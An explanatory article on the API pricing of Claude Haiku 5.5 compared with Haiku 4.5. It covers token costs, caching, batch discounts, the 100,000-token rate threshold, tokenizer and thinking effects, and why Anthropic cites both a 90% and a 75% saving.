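# Claude Haiku 5.5: what it costs and how much cheaper it is than Haiku 4.5

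## What does Claude Haiku 5.5 cost, and what is the customer paying for?

Claude Haiku 5.5 is a small, fast language model from the American AI company Anthropic that takes in text and images and replies in text. Anthropic released it on 7 October 2026 as the successor to Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out on 15 October 2025 according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5*. It is the cheapest model in a family that includes the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, both released in the preceding weeks. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, a reference page for developers, recommends it for high-volume work that needs a quick response, such as classification (sorting support messages by topic), extraction (pulling names and amounts out of invoices) and routing (deciding which system or larger model should handle a request). *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model* (Riley, 2026) also lists summaries,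 live customer support and browser automation among its main uses. No other Anthropic model is faster at standard speed, although the Opus models are faster in their fast mode (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*).

People can use Haiku 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude app on free and paid plans. Businesses that send requests in bulk use the API, which connects their software to the model and through which Anthropic bills them. The API price depends on the length of the prompt, which is everything the customer sends in one request, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Anthropic charges $0.10 for a million tokens of input to Haiku 5.5 and $0.50 for a million tokens of output, one-tenth of Haiku 4.5's prices. For longer prompts, it charges $0.50 and $2.50, half of Haiku 4.5's prices.

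### Tokens, input and output

Before a language model processes text, a component called the tokenizer splits it into tokens. A short common word is often a single token, while a rare word or a string of digits may be split into several. The same text can produce different numbers of tokens on different models, and Haiku 5.5's newer tokenizer produces more than Haiku 4.5's. The number also depends on the language and type of content.

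A single token costs a tiny fraction of a cent, so Anthropic quotes prices per million tokens (MTok). *Pricing*, Anthropic's full price list, puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, a large page of technical documentation at about 25,000 and a research paper in PDF form at about 125,000. A million tokens is therefore roughly 400 average web pages. Having Haiku 5.5 read all 400, one page per request, costs 10 cents. The same number of tokens costs a dollar on Haiku 4.5.

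Input includes the user's question, any instructions, attached documents and images, and the earlier conversation, which chat software normally resends with each new message. Tools also add input. If a customer lets the model call a function, such as a lookup in an order database, the prompt includes a description of that function, and the API adds its own instruction of at least 286 tokens on Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's ready-made browser controls add about 6,600 tokens on the models that support them. For a business that classifies messages of 200 tokens each, the fixed instructions and tool descriptions can easily take up more tokens than the messages.

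Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, on Haiku 4.5 and on Haiku 5.5 at either rate. Output is everything the model generates in reply, including what Anthropic calls thinking, which is text in which the model works towards an answer before giving it. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, published on launch day, the programmer Willison (2026) reports what it cost to ask the model for a drawing, in the form of code, of a pelican riding a bicycle. The prompt was 27 tokens long. With the effort setting, which steers how much the model thinks and writes, at its maximum, the reply ran to 67,647 tokens and the request cost 3.38 cents, of which the input accounted for less than a thousandth of a cent. At low effort the same request cost 0.094 cents, which works out at about 1,870 tokens of output. That was enough for a complete drawing, so most of the 67,647 tokens were probably thinking.

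### Prompt caching and batch processing

Anthropic offers two standing discounts, and customers with bulk work can often use both.

Prompt caching is for prompts that begin the same way every time. For example, a company that sorts support messages sends the same instructions and list of categories with each one, and without caching it pays the full input price for them every time. With caching, the API stores the repeated opening on the first request. This cache write costs 1.25 times the input price if the copy is stored for five minutes, and twice the input price if it is stored for an hour. Later requests that open with the same text reuse the copy, and each of these cache reads costs one-tenth of the input price.

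Caching saves money after one reuse with the five-minute cache and after two with the one-hour cache, even though the write costs more than ordinary input. If the repeated part costs one unit to send as ordinary input, sending it twice costs 2 units without caching, 1.35 with the five-minute cache (1.25 for the write and 0.1 for the read), and 2.1 with the one-hour cache. Sending it three times costs 3 units without caching and 2.2 with the one-hour cache.

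Over a long run of requests, caching cuts the cost of the repeated part by close to 90%. For example, if 10,000 tokens of instructions are sent with each of 1,000 short messages at Haiku 5.5's lower rate, the instructions alone cost $1.00 without caching. With the five-minute cache they cost about 10 cents, provided the requests are close enough together that the stored copy never expires. On Haiku 4.5 the two figures are $10.00 and about $1.01.

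Cache reads on Haiku 5.5 cost one-tenth of the input price, the same ratio as on Haiku 4.5. On Anthropic's larger models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, they cost one-twentieth of the input price.

Anthropic halves the price of both input and output for batch processing, in which the customer submits a large set of requests and collects the results later. This suits work that can wait, such as an overnight run that summarizes the day's customer calls, but not a live chat. The discount combines with caching, so a cache read inside a batch costs $0.005 per MTok at Haiku 5.5's lower rate, one-twentieth of the ordinary input price.

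### The rates beside those of Haiku 4.5

The table compares the two models' prices in US dollars per million tokens (MTok). The Haiku 4.5 prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card dated 31 August, five weeks before Haiku 5.5 came out. The Haiku 5.5 prices come from Anthropic's price list of 13 November 2026.

| | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5, lower rate (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | Haiku 5.5, higher rate (prompts over 100,000 tokens) |
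|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Output | $5.00 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Cache write, 5 minutes | $1.25 | $0.125 | $0.625 |
| Cache write, 1 hour | $2.00 | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| Cache read | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Batch input | $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.25 |
| Batch output | $2.50 | $0.25 | $1.25 |

In every row, the lower rate is exactly one-tenth of the Haiku 4.5 price and the higher rate is exactly half. The ratios are the same in every row because Anthropic sets cache and batch prices as fixed multiples of the ordinary prices, and it uses the same multiples for both models. Output also costs five times as much as input on both models, so a change in the input price changes every other price in proportion.

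This makes the saving easy to work out. Let I be the number of ordinary input tokens in a request, W the tokens written to the five-minute cache, L those written to the one-hour cache, R the tokens read from a cache and O the output tokens, all in millions. On Haiku 4.5 the request costs, in dollars:

1.00 × I + 1.25 × W + 2.00 × L + 0.10 × R + 5.00 × O

If the prompt is within the threshold, each of the five prices for Haiku 5.5 is one-tenth of the Haiku 4.5 price, so the total bill is also one-tenth, whatever the five quantities are. Above the threshold, each price is half the Haiku 4.5 price, so the bill is half as well. Batch processing halves the bill on both models, so the ratio doesn't change.

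A request that contains a 40,000-token contract and asks for a 200-token answer costs 4.1 cents on Haiku 4.5 and 0.41 cents on Haiku 5.5, nearly all of it for input. A request that contains a 500-token brief and asks for 4,000 tokens of text costs 2.05 cents on Haiku 4.5 and 0.205 cents on Haiku 5.5, nearly all of it for output. The saving is 90% in both cases. A business can estimate its new bill from its old one without knowing how its spending divides between input, output and caching, but it does need to know how much it spends on prompts over 100,000 tokens.

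All of this assumes equal token counts, but the new tokenizer raises the counts. This is one reason Anthropic puts the average saving at about 75%.

At the higher rate, the "half the old price" comparison also applies only to prompts between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, because Haiku 4.5 could not take longer ones. Its context window, the most text a model can handle at once, is 200,000 tokens, compared with a million for Haiku 5.5. A customer with a longer prompt would have had to split the text or pay for a larger model.

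### Charges that are not for tokens

A few charges don't depend on the model's token prices, and they make up a larger share of a customer's bill now that tokens are so cheap. The clearest example is web search, for which Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent per search, on top of the tokens. At Haiku 5.5's lower rate, one cent also buys 100,000 input tokens, the longest prompt that qualifies for that rate.

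A request that runs one search, takes in 20,000 tokens and generates 1,000 costs 3.5 cents on Haiku 4.5, of which 2.5 cents is for the tokens and 1 cent is for the search. On Haiku 5.5 the tokens cost 0.25 cents and the search still costs 1 cent, so the total is 1.25 cents, or 64% less. If the customer already has a web page's address, fetching it costs only the price of the page's tokens.

Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs agents on the customer's behalf, also charges for more than tokens. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many successive requests, using tools.) The service costs $0.08 for each hour that a session is active, plus tokens, and does not offer batch prices. Eight cents buys 800,000 input tokens at Haiku 5.5's lower rate, or 80,000 on Haiku 4.5. Simple classification or extraction, where the customer sends text and gets back a label or a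 few fields, incurs none of these extra charges, so the customer pays only for tokens.

### How the 100,000-token threshold works

Once a prompt to Haiku 5.5 exceeds 100,000 tokens, Anthropic charges a higher rate for the entire request, both input and output. This differs from income tax, where a higher rate usually applies only to the income above a threshold. A prompt of 120,000 tokens costs 6 cents before any output. It would cost 2 cents if the higher rate applied only to the last 20,000 tokens.

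A request with 100,000 tokens of input, the most allowed at the lower rate, and 1,000 of output costs $0.0100 for the input and $0.0005 for the output, or $0.0105 in total. Adding one token to the prompt raises the total fivefold to $0.0525, with $0.0500 for the input and $0.0025 for the output. A million such requests cost $10,500 if the prompts stay just within the limit and $52,500 if they run just over it. On Haiku 4.5 they would cost about $105,000 in either case, so the new model is cheaper for the same number of tokens even above the limit.

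Only input counts towards the 100,000 tokens, but the resulting rate also applies to the reply. Willison's 67,647-token drawing came from a 27-token prompt, so it fell under the lower rate, and would have even at the model's limit of 128,000 output tokens. But in a conversation, a long reply usually becomes part of the next prompt and counts from then on.

Anthropic counts both cache reads and cache writes toward the prompt length that determines the rate. For example, a request that reads 95,000 tokens from the cache, adds 10,000 new ones and gets 1,000 back has a prompt of 105,000 tokens, so the higher rate applies to all of its tokens. The cache read costs $0.00475, the new input $0.005 and the output $0.0025, for a total of about 1.2 cents. If cached tokens were exempt, the prompt would count as 10,000 tokens and the same request would cost about a quarter of a cent. Customers who keep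 a lot of reference material in the cache are the most likely to overlook this, because each cached token costs so little.

Anthropic prices each request separately. When a growing conversation passes 100,000 tokens, Anthropic charges more only for the requests above that threshold and does not reprice earlier ones. If the software then shortens the conversation to below the threshold, the next request goes back to the lower rate. Batch customers also benefit from this rule. A batch of 10,000 requests with 5,000 tokens each contains 50 million input tokens, but each prompt is far below the threshold, so Anthropic charges the lower batch rate for the whole batch and the input costs $2.50.

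Most customers will rarely pay the higher rate. Riley reports that, according to Anthropic, about 90% of requests to Haiku 4.5 had prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Customers whose prompts are close to that length can check them with Anthropic's token-counting service before sending them. The count has to be for Haiku 5.5, since a count for Haiku 4.5 will be too low.

The rule is also unusual for Anthropic, which charges the same price per token on its other recent models whether a request has 9,000 tokens or 900,000.

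### Cloud platforms and regional processing

Haiku 5.5 has been available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft since launch. Many companies prefer to buy it through a cloud provider they already have a contract and monthly invoice with. Whether they pay the same price as Anthropic's direct customers depends on who runs the service.

Anthropic itself operates some of these offerings, including Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and Claude in Microsoft Foundry. On both, it charges its standard prices and converts the total into Claude Consumption Units, worth one cent each, which appear on the customer's Amazon or Microsoft bill. The conversion adds no cost, so $10.50 worth of tokens appears as 1,050 units.

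On Amazon Bedrock, and on the version of the Google Cloud service that Google manages, the cloud provider publishes the prices and bills the customer. The basic rates there also appear to match Anthropic's. *Claude Haiku 5.5 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex.ai, listed Bedrock, Google and Microsoft's Azure at $0.10 for input, $0.50 for output and $0.01 for cache reads on the day after the launch. Anthropic's August rate card likewise lists Haiku 4.5 at $1 for input and $5 for output on every platform. The tracker's figures cover only the lower rate, so a customer who plans to send long prompts through Bedrock or Google would need to check the provider's own list for the higher one.

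By default, Anthropic may process a request anywhere in the world. Customers who require processing within the United States, usually for legal or contractual reasons, pay 10% more for every type of token, including cached ones. This raises Haiku 5.5's prices to $0.11 for input and $0.55 for output within the threshold, and to $0.55 for input and $2.75 for output above it. The surcharge applies on Anthropic's own API and on the cloud services that Anthropic operates. Bedrock and the Google-managed service set their own regional prices.

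Anthropic's own API did not offer this choice for Haiku 4.5. Bedrock and Google did offer regional processing, at $1.10 and $5.50, also 10% above the standard price. If the premium is 10% on both models, switching still saves 90% or 50%. A customer who moves from worldwide processing on Haiku 4.5 to US-only processing on Haiku 5.5 saves slightly less, 89% within the threshold and 45% above it.

### How long the prices have held

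These are list prices. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts with large customers case by case, so a business with a discount on Haiku 4.5 may see a different percentage from the one in the table, depending on the discount it negotiates for Haiku 5.5.

The list prices have not changed since launch. The input and output prices that Willison and others reported on 7 October 2026 match those on Anthropic's price list of 13 November and on its product page for prospective customers, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, as of 23 November. Haiku 4.5 kept its prices of $1 and $5 from its release until its successor appeared almost a year later. Anthropic has committed not to retire Haiku 5.5 before 7 October 2027, but that commitment does not cover price.

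## Does the same job still use the same number of tokens?

The same job usually uses more tokens on Haiku 5.5. Its tokenizer splits the same text into about 30% more tokens than Haiku 4.5's. Haiku 5.5 also uses thinking by default, which adds output tokens that many Haiku 4.5 requests didn't have. For prompts within the threshold, the tokenizer reduces the cost saving only from 90% to about 87%. Thinking can reduce it much further, especially on jobs with a short prompt and a one-word answer.

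### The new tokenizer

Haiku 5.5 uses the tokenizer that Anthropic introduced earlier in 2026 with Opus 4.7, one of its larger models. The figure of about 30% more tokens comes from Anthropic's developer documentation. Willison ran one long prompt through a token counter for both Haikus and got about 1.25 times as many tokens for Haiku 5.5. He called this a hidden price increase.

Within the threshold, each token costs 0.10 times the old price, but the same text uses 1.3 times as many tokens. The text therefore costs 0.10 × 1.3 = 0.13 times what it did, a saving of 87%. Above the threshold, it costs 0.50 × 1.3 = 0.65 times what it did, a saving of 35%. The 40,000-token contract from the previous section, which cost 4.1 cents on Haiku 4.5, therefore costs about 0.53 cents, rather than the 0.41 cents it would cost if the token count were unchanged.

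The tokenizer adds 30% to the bill both within the threshold and above it. Within the threshold, the bill before that increase is a tenth of the old one, so the saving falls from 90% to 87%. Above the threshold, it is half of the old one, so the saving falls from 50% to 35%.

The increase also depends on the type of content. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, it gave a range of 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*. Willison found no sign that any earlier Claude model had changed its tokenizer, so the range should also hold for a move from Haiku 4.5. The table shows the saving at each end of the range, at Willison's measurement, and at Anthropic's figure for Haiku 5.5.

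| Tokens compared with Haiku 4.5 | Saving at the lower rate | Saving at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 times | 90% | 50% |
| 1.25 times | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| 1.30 times | 87% | 35% |
| 1.35 times | 86.5% | 32.5% |

A business that processes computer code, or text in Japanese or Arabic, can't assume that its own ratio is 1.3. It can measure the ratio by running a few hundred typical prompts through Anthropic's token-counting service, once for each model, and dividing one total by the other. The ratio hardly matters for prompts well below the threshold, where the saving varies by only 3.5 points across the whole range. It matters more for long prompts, because the saving there is smaller and a higher count can push a prompt over the threshold.

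The tokenizer affects replies as well as prompts. A reply that used 200 tokens on Haiku 4.5 uses about 260 on Haiku 5.5, even if every word is the same.

### Thinking and effort

On Haiku 4.5, customers who wanted the model to think before answering had to turn thinking on and set a budget, the maximum number of tokens it could use for thinking. Haiku 5.5 does not accept these budgets. It uses what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to think and for how long. Customers guide this with the effort setting, which can be low, medium, high, xhigh or max. According to Anthropic's product page, Haiku 5.5 is the first Haiku with this setting.

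Haiku 5.5 has thinking on by default, with effort set to medium. A customer who never used thinking on Haiku 4.5 and changes only the model name may therefore start paying for it. Thinking is billed at output prices, so 500 tokens of thinking cost the same as 2,500 tokens of prompt.

Sources disagree about whether customers can turn off thinking on Haiku 5.5. Willison writes that they can't, but Anthropic's documentation suggests they can. Its comparison of current models labels thinking "always on" for Opus 5.5 and the more expensive Fable 5.1, but not for Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* explains that Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that turns off thinking before an answer. The earlier Sonnet 5 also had thinking on by default, and Willison noted when writing about it that customers could disable it. Going by the documentation, thinking on Haiku 5.5 is on by default but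 customers can probably turn it off, though a label in a table is weaker evidence than instructions for doing so. Customers who find no such setting can still choose low effort, and adaptive thinking lets the model skip thinking on easy requests.

Willison's pelican drawing cost 36 times as much at the max effort setting as at low, and took 5 minutes and 9 seconds instead of 7 seconds. The bicycle's frame came out well at every level except low. Medium effort was enough for that, so most of the cost of max effort went toward other improvements, if any. Willison tried only one request, with one drawing at each level, and a drawing takes more reasoning than a support message.

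The test also shows that raising the effort level can cancel out the whole price cut. The low-effort reply would have come to about 1,440 tokens on Haiku 4.5 and cost about 0.72 cents. Haiku 5.5 cost 0.094 cents at low effort, which is 87% less, and 3.38 cents at max effort, which is nearly five times as much.

### How much thinking cancels the saving

Within the threshold, a job can use ten times as many output tokens before its output costs as much as it did on Haiku 4.5. A 1,000-token answer cost half a cent on the old model, and half a cent buys 10,000 output tokens on the new one. The same answer now takes about 1,300 tokens because of the tokenizer, which leaves 8,700 for thinking. Above the threshold, half a cent buys only 2,000 output tokens, which leaves 700 for thinking.

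The saving on input can pay for some thinking too. Suppose that a request on Haiku 4.5 has I input tokens and O output tokens, with no thinking, and that Haiku 5.5 adds T tokens of thinking. In millionths of a dollar, the costs are:

- Haiku 4.5: I + 5 × O
- Haiku 5.5, lower rate: 0.13 × I + 0.65 × O + 0.5 × T
- Haiku 5.5, higher rate: 0.65 × I + 3.25 × O + 2.5 × T

At the lower rate, the two models cost the same when T = 1.74 × I + 8.7 × O. At the higher rate, they cost the same when T = 0.14 × I + 0.7 × O. At the lower rate, Haiku 5.5 can therefore do much more thinking on a long document than on a short message before it costs as much as Haiku 4.5.

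The next table applies this to two jobs at the lower rate. The first sorts a support message and uses 1,000 input tokens (mostly instructions) and 10 output tokens on Haiku 4.5. The second summarizes a document and uses 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens.

| Thinking tokens per request | Sorting a message | Summarizing a document |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% cheaper | 87% cheaper |
| 200 | 77% cheaper | 86% cheaper |
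| 500 | 63% cheaper | 85% cheaper |
| 1,000 | 39% cheaper | 83% cheaper |
| 2,000 | 8% more expensive | 79% cheaper |

Adaptive thinking should keep the number of output tokens low for a job as easy as sorting messages, but the customer has to measure it to be sure. The API reports this number with every reply, so a trial run of a few hundred messages at low and medium effort is enough to see the difference.

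Thinking affects the saving more when instructions are cached, because caching lowers the price of input on both models but not the price of output. Without caching, a request with 10,000 tokens of instructions, a 100-token message and a 10-token answer would need about 17,700 tokens of thinking to cancel the saving. If both models read the instructions from the cache, it would need only about 2,000. Businesses that already cache their instructions therefore have the most reason to check their effort setting.

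### Old settings that change the token count

Two settings that customers may have carried over from Haiku 4.5 can also affect the bill.

One is the limit on the length of a reply, which developers set with a parameter called max_tokens. Thinking counts towards this limit, and the new tokenizer uses it up faster. According to a summary by the German news site KIberblick, Anthropic's migration guide advises customers to set the limit again. If they keep a tight limit, the model may reach it while still thinking and stop before writing any of the answer. The customer then pays for the thinking and has to send the request again. With a limit of 300 tokens, for example, an answer that took 200 tokens with the old tokenizer now takes about 260, leaving only 40 for thinking.

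The other is prefill, in which the developer writes the first few words of the reply and the model continues from there. On Haiku 4.5, developers could use it to get a label or a list of fields without a polite opening sentence. Haiku 5.5 rejects prefill, but developers can instead use tools or structured outputs, which hold the reply to a fixed format. Tools make the prompt longer. The API's own 286-token instruction alone costs $2.86 per 100,000 requests at the lower rate, which adds about a fifth to the cost of the message-sorting job in the table.

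### Tokens per completed task

Counting tokens for a fixed text doesn't measure how many tokens a model uses on a task. Newer models can use more or fewer than the ones they replace, and Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models have recently done both.

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, measures the average cost per task in its Intelligence Index, a collection of difficult tests. The company's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 at max effort used about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6, and took about three times as many turns (each a single request and reply) on agent tasks. Without its introductory discount, Sonnet 5 had the same price per token as Sonnet 4.6, but it cost more per task than Opus 4.8, a larger model.

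By contrast, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 typically needs far fewer tokens than Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5.5 launched at Sonnet 5's discounted price per token, but its cost per task is up to 30% lower because it uses fewer tokens, according to Anthropic's own testing.

Effort changes the cost per task on larger models as well. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 5.5 cost $0.98 per task at low effort and $10.04 at max, while its score on the Index rose from 35 to 58. Haiku 5.5 scored 36 at max effort, slightly above Opus 5.5 at low. That score reflects a lot of thinking, so a customer who runs Haiku 5.5 at medium or low effort to save money should not expect the same results.

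For agents, the number of turns can matter more than the length of any one reply. An agent usually resends the whole conversation at each turn, so the total input grows much faster than the number of turns. Suppose an agent on Haiku 4.5 finishes a job in 10 turns, each adding 2,000 tokens to the conversation. It sends 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 110,000 input tokens in total, which cost 11 cents without caching. If Haiku 5.5 also takes 10 turns, each adding 2,600 tokens because of the tokenizer, the input costs 1.4 cents. If it takes 30 turns, as the Sonnet 5 result shows a new model might, it sends about 1.2 million input tokens, which cost 12 cents. That is slightly more than the input cost on Haiku 4.5, even though every prompt stays within the threshold.

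There is no particular reason to expect Haiku 5.5 to take three times as many turns, and a more capable model may well take fewer. But a business that runs agents still has to run some typical jobs on both models and compare the total costs, because it can't work out its new bill from the price list alone.

### Whether better answers save retries

A more capable model can also save money by failing less often. Rijo lists Anthropic's launch-day test results for both models. Haiku 5.5 completed 72.4% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, while Haiku 4.5 completed 15.7%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which consists of professional tasks done by typing commands, Haiku 5.5 scored 39.2% and Haiku 4.5 scored zero.

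If a customer repeats a task until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance p of success, the task takes 1/p attempts on average. At the OSWorld success rates, Haiku 4.5 would need about 6.4 attempts and Haiku 5.5 about 1.4. If an attempt involves the same text on both models and costs 87% less on Haiku 5.5, a completed task costs about 97% less. Haiku 5.5 would have to use 35 times as much text per attempt for a completed task to cost the same as on Haiku 4.5.

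The real savings from fewer retries are likely to be smaller than this. A model that fails a task once will often fail it again, so retrying helps less than the formula assumes. Few businesses would have used Haiku 4.5 for work it failed five times out of six. For tasks like those in Terminal-Bench, where Haiku 4.5 never succeeded, there were no retry costs to save, but Haiku 5.5 makes some of that work possible on a small model for the first time.

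Most bulk work is easier, so fewer retries save little. If Haiku 4.5 sorts 95% of messages correctly and Haiku 5.5 sorts 99%, the average number of attempts falls from 1.05 to 1.01, which saves about 4%.

Higher accuracy saves more money if the customer sends failures to a larger model. Sonnet 5.5 costs 20 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5 at the lower rate. Sorting 100,000 messages with Haiku 5.5, at 1,000 old input tokens each and without thinking, costs $13.65. Passing 5% of them to Sonnet 5.5 adds another $13.65, doubling the bill, while passing 1% adds only $2.73. *Claude Haiku 5.5 vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 can read any thinking Haiku 5.5 has already done, and so can make use of it, when they take over a conversation on Anthropic's own API or Google Cloud.

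If a person corrects the failures, their time costs far more than the tokens. One minute of work at $20 an hour costs 33 cents, as much as sorting about 2,400 messages with Haiku 5.5. A higher effort setting then saves money if it prevents even a few mistakes. Adding 200 tokens of thinking to each of 100,000 messages costs $10, the same as 30 minutes of that person's time.

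## How can the saving be both 90% and about 75%?

Both figures come from Anthropic, and they can both be right because they measure different things. The price per token is 90% lower for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. The average cost of running the model is about 75% lower, which takes into account prompts of every length and the extra tokens from the new tokenizer.

The average saving is below 90% because the price of long prompts fell by only half. Long prompts made up about 10% of requests to Haiku 4.5, but a long request usually costs more than a short one. An average saving of 75% suggests that long prompts accounted for roughly a quarter of what customers spent.

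### Where the two figures come from

Haiku 5.5 costs around 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5 on average, according to Anthropic figures reported in *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* (Kanchwala, 2026). The saving is 90% for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, which made up about 90% of requests to Haiku 4.5, and 50% for longer prompts.

Anyone can check the 90% and 50% figures against the published prices. The 75% figure also depends on how customers used Haiku 4.5, and only Anthropic has usage data for all customers.

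News reports differed in which figure they put first. Rijo puts 90% in the headline and limits it to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Kanchwala puts 75% in the headline, and Riley begins by saying that the new model costs roughly a quarter as much to run as the old one. Both then explain the threshold. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Haiku 5.5 is here*, gives only the average, "nearly 75%", and does not mention the threshold. The same paragraph lists the old and new input prices as $1 and $0.10, a 90% drop, so a careful reader might think one of the numbers is a mistake.

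Anthropic's product page says that customers can save up to 90% with prompt caching. Haiku 4.5 has the same caching discount, so this 90% is not part of the saving from switching models.

### Two partial explanations

Aleinikov writes that the average saving is about 75% once the new tokenizer is counted. KIberblick instead says Anthropic expects customers to save 75% on average because about 90% of earlier requests were below the threshold. The tokenizer and the threshold both matter, but neither fully explains the gap.

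The tokenizer splits the same text into 30% more tokens, which lowers the saving on short prompts only from 90% to 87%. It would have to produce 2.5 times as many tokens to lower the saving to 75%.

The threshold has a similarly small effect if every request counts equally. With 90% of requests saving 90% and the other 10% saving 50%, the average is:

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%

Including the tokenizer changes the two savings to 87% and 35%, and the average to:

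0.9 × 87% + 0.1 × 35% = 81.8%

That is still about seven percentage points more than Anthropic's figure.

### Why long prompts count for more

The calculations above give equal weight to a request that costs a tenth of a cent and one that costs 15 cents, but the second adds 150 times as much to a bill.

Suppose a customer sends ten requests to Haiku 4.5. Nine have short prompts and cost 1 cent each, and one has a long prompt and costs 2.7 cents, for a total of 11.7 cents. On Haiku 5.5, including the tokenizer's effect, the nine short requests cost 1.17 cents in total and the long one costs about 1.76 cents. The new total is about 2.93 cents, so the customer saves 75%, although nine of the ten requests became 87% cheaper.

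The same reasoning can be run backwards to estimate how customers divided their spending. Let s be the share of spending on Haiku 4.5 that went to short prompts, so that 1 − s went to long ones. At list prices, without the tokenizer, an average saving of 75% means that:

0.9 × s + 0.5 × (1 − s) = 0.75

This gives s = 0.625. Short prompts would have accounted for 62.5% of spending and long ones for 37.5%. With the tokenizer, the equation becomes:

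0.87 × s + 0.35 × (1 − s) = 0.75

Now s is about 0.77, so short prompts would have accounted for 77% of spending and long ones for 23%.

The second result is probably closer to the truth, because Kanchwala and Riley both report that Anthropic's average already includes the tokenizer's effect. But they describe that effect as "slightly more tokens per task", which sounds like less than 30%. The 30% is for a fixed text, and Haiku 5.5 may write less per task. If the increase per task was 10%, long prompts would have accounted for about 32% of spending. If it was 25%, as Willison measured on one long prompt, long prompts would have accounted for a quarter.

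All of these estimates assume that Anthropic weighted its average by spending. That is the natural meaning of a claim about what a model costs to run, but neither Kanchwala nor Riley describes the calculation. Anthropic could instead have averaged the savings of individual customers, or compared the cost of a set of test tasks. In either case, we could not work out from the 75% how spending was divided.

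### Whether those shares are realistic

If long requests made up 10% of requests and 23% of spending, the average long request cost 2.7 times as much as the average short one. If they made up 37.5% of spending, it cost 5.4 times as much. Both ratios are plausible, and the limits of Haiku 4.5 help explain why they aren't higher.

Haiku 4.5 accepted prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, only twice the threshold, so a prompt's input cost at most 20 cents at the ordinary price. If it had accepted a million tokens, as Haiku 5.5 does, a few enormous prompts could have made up most of the spending. Some short prompts were also expensive, because Haiku 4.5 could generate up to 64,000 tokens in reply (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and a reply of that length cost 32 cents.

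Even so, the ratios would be surprisingly low if every customer paid the full input price. A prompt of 150,000 tokens would then cost 15 cents. If that were 2.7 times the cost of an average short request, the short request would cost about 5.6 cents, the price of roughly 55,000 input tokens. That is a lot for a model that many customers use to sort messages.

Caching makes the low ratios more plausible. Very long prompts often come from an agent or a long conversation, where nearly all the text repeats the previous request and the model can read it cheaply from the cache. The table shows how two requests on Haiku 4.5 could produce the ratio of 2.7.

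| | Short request | Long request, mostly cached |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | 6,000 tokens, 0.60 cents | None |
| Cache read | None | 145,000 tokens, 1.45 cents |
| Cache write, 5 minutes | None | 5,000 tokens, 0.63 cents |
| Output | 500 tokens, 0.25 cents | 500 tokens, 0.25 cents |
| Total | 0.85 cents | 2.33 cents |

The long request has 25 times as much input as the short one but costs only 2.7 times as much. Anthropic's real mix of requests is certainly more varied. The example shows only that the company's three figures (90% of requests, a 90% cut and a 75% average) can all be true in ordinary use.

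### What these estimates leave out

The first omission is the thinking that Haiku 5.5 adds by default. If Anthropic applied the new prices and token counts to old requests, the 75% doesn't include added thinking, and customers who start paying for it will save less. If Anthropic ran the same tasks on both models, the 75% already includes it, and long prompts would have made up a smaller share of the old spending. For example, if added thinking cost the equivalent of 5% of the old bill, that share would be about 13% instead of 23%.

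Some prompts also move from the lower rate to the higher one. In KIberblick's example, a prompt of 80,000 tokens on Haiku 4.5 becomes 30% longer on Haiku 5.5, or 104,000 tokens, so it costs 35% less than before instead of 87% less. The same happens to any prompt that had between about 77,000 and 100,000 tokens on Haiku 4.5.

So it matters which tokenizer Anthropic used to arrive at the 90% figure. The requests went to Haiku 4.5, so the simplest reading is that Anthropic used that model's token counts. In that case, fewer than 90% of the same requests would qualify for the lower rate on Haiku 5.5. If Anthropic recounted them with the new tokenizer, the figure can stay at 90%.

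The estimate that 23% of spending went to long prompts is the same either way, because it depends on the prices and the average saving, not the number of requests. But that 23% would be spread over more requests. If 13% of requests were over the threshold in new tokens, for example, each long request would have cost about twice as much as a short one, instead of 2.7 times as much.

Because "around 75%" is also rounded, the actual saving could be anywhere from about 73% to 77%, which would put the share of spending on long prompts between 27% and 19%.

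### Why the average doesn't predict one customer's bill

Suppose Haiku 4.5 had only two customers, one who spent $77 sorting short messages and another who spent $23 analysing long documents. After they switch to Haiku 5.5, the first pays about $10 and the second about $15, including the tokenizer's effect and assuming no added thinking. Together they pay $25 instead of $100, a saving of 75%, but the first saves 87% and the second saves 35%.

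Real customers are often like these two, because a business tends to use a small model for one or two kinds of work. A company that sorts support messages may never send a prompt over 100,000 tokens, while a company that analyses annual reports may rarely send a shorter one. An average weighted by spending also reflects the largest customers most, so a thousand small businesses could all save 87% without changing it much.

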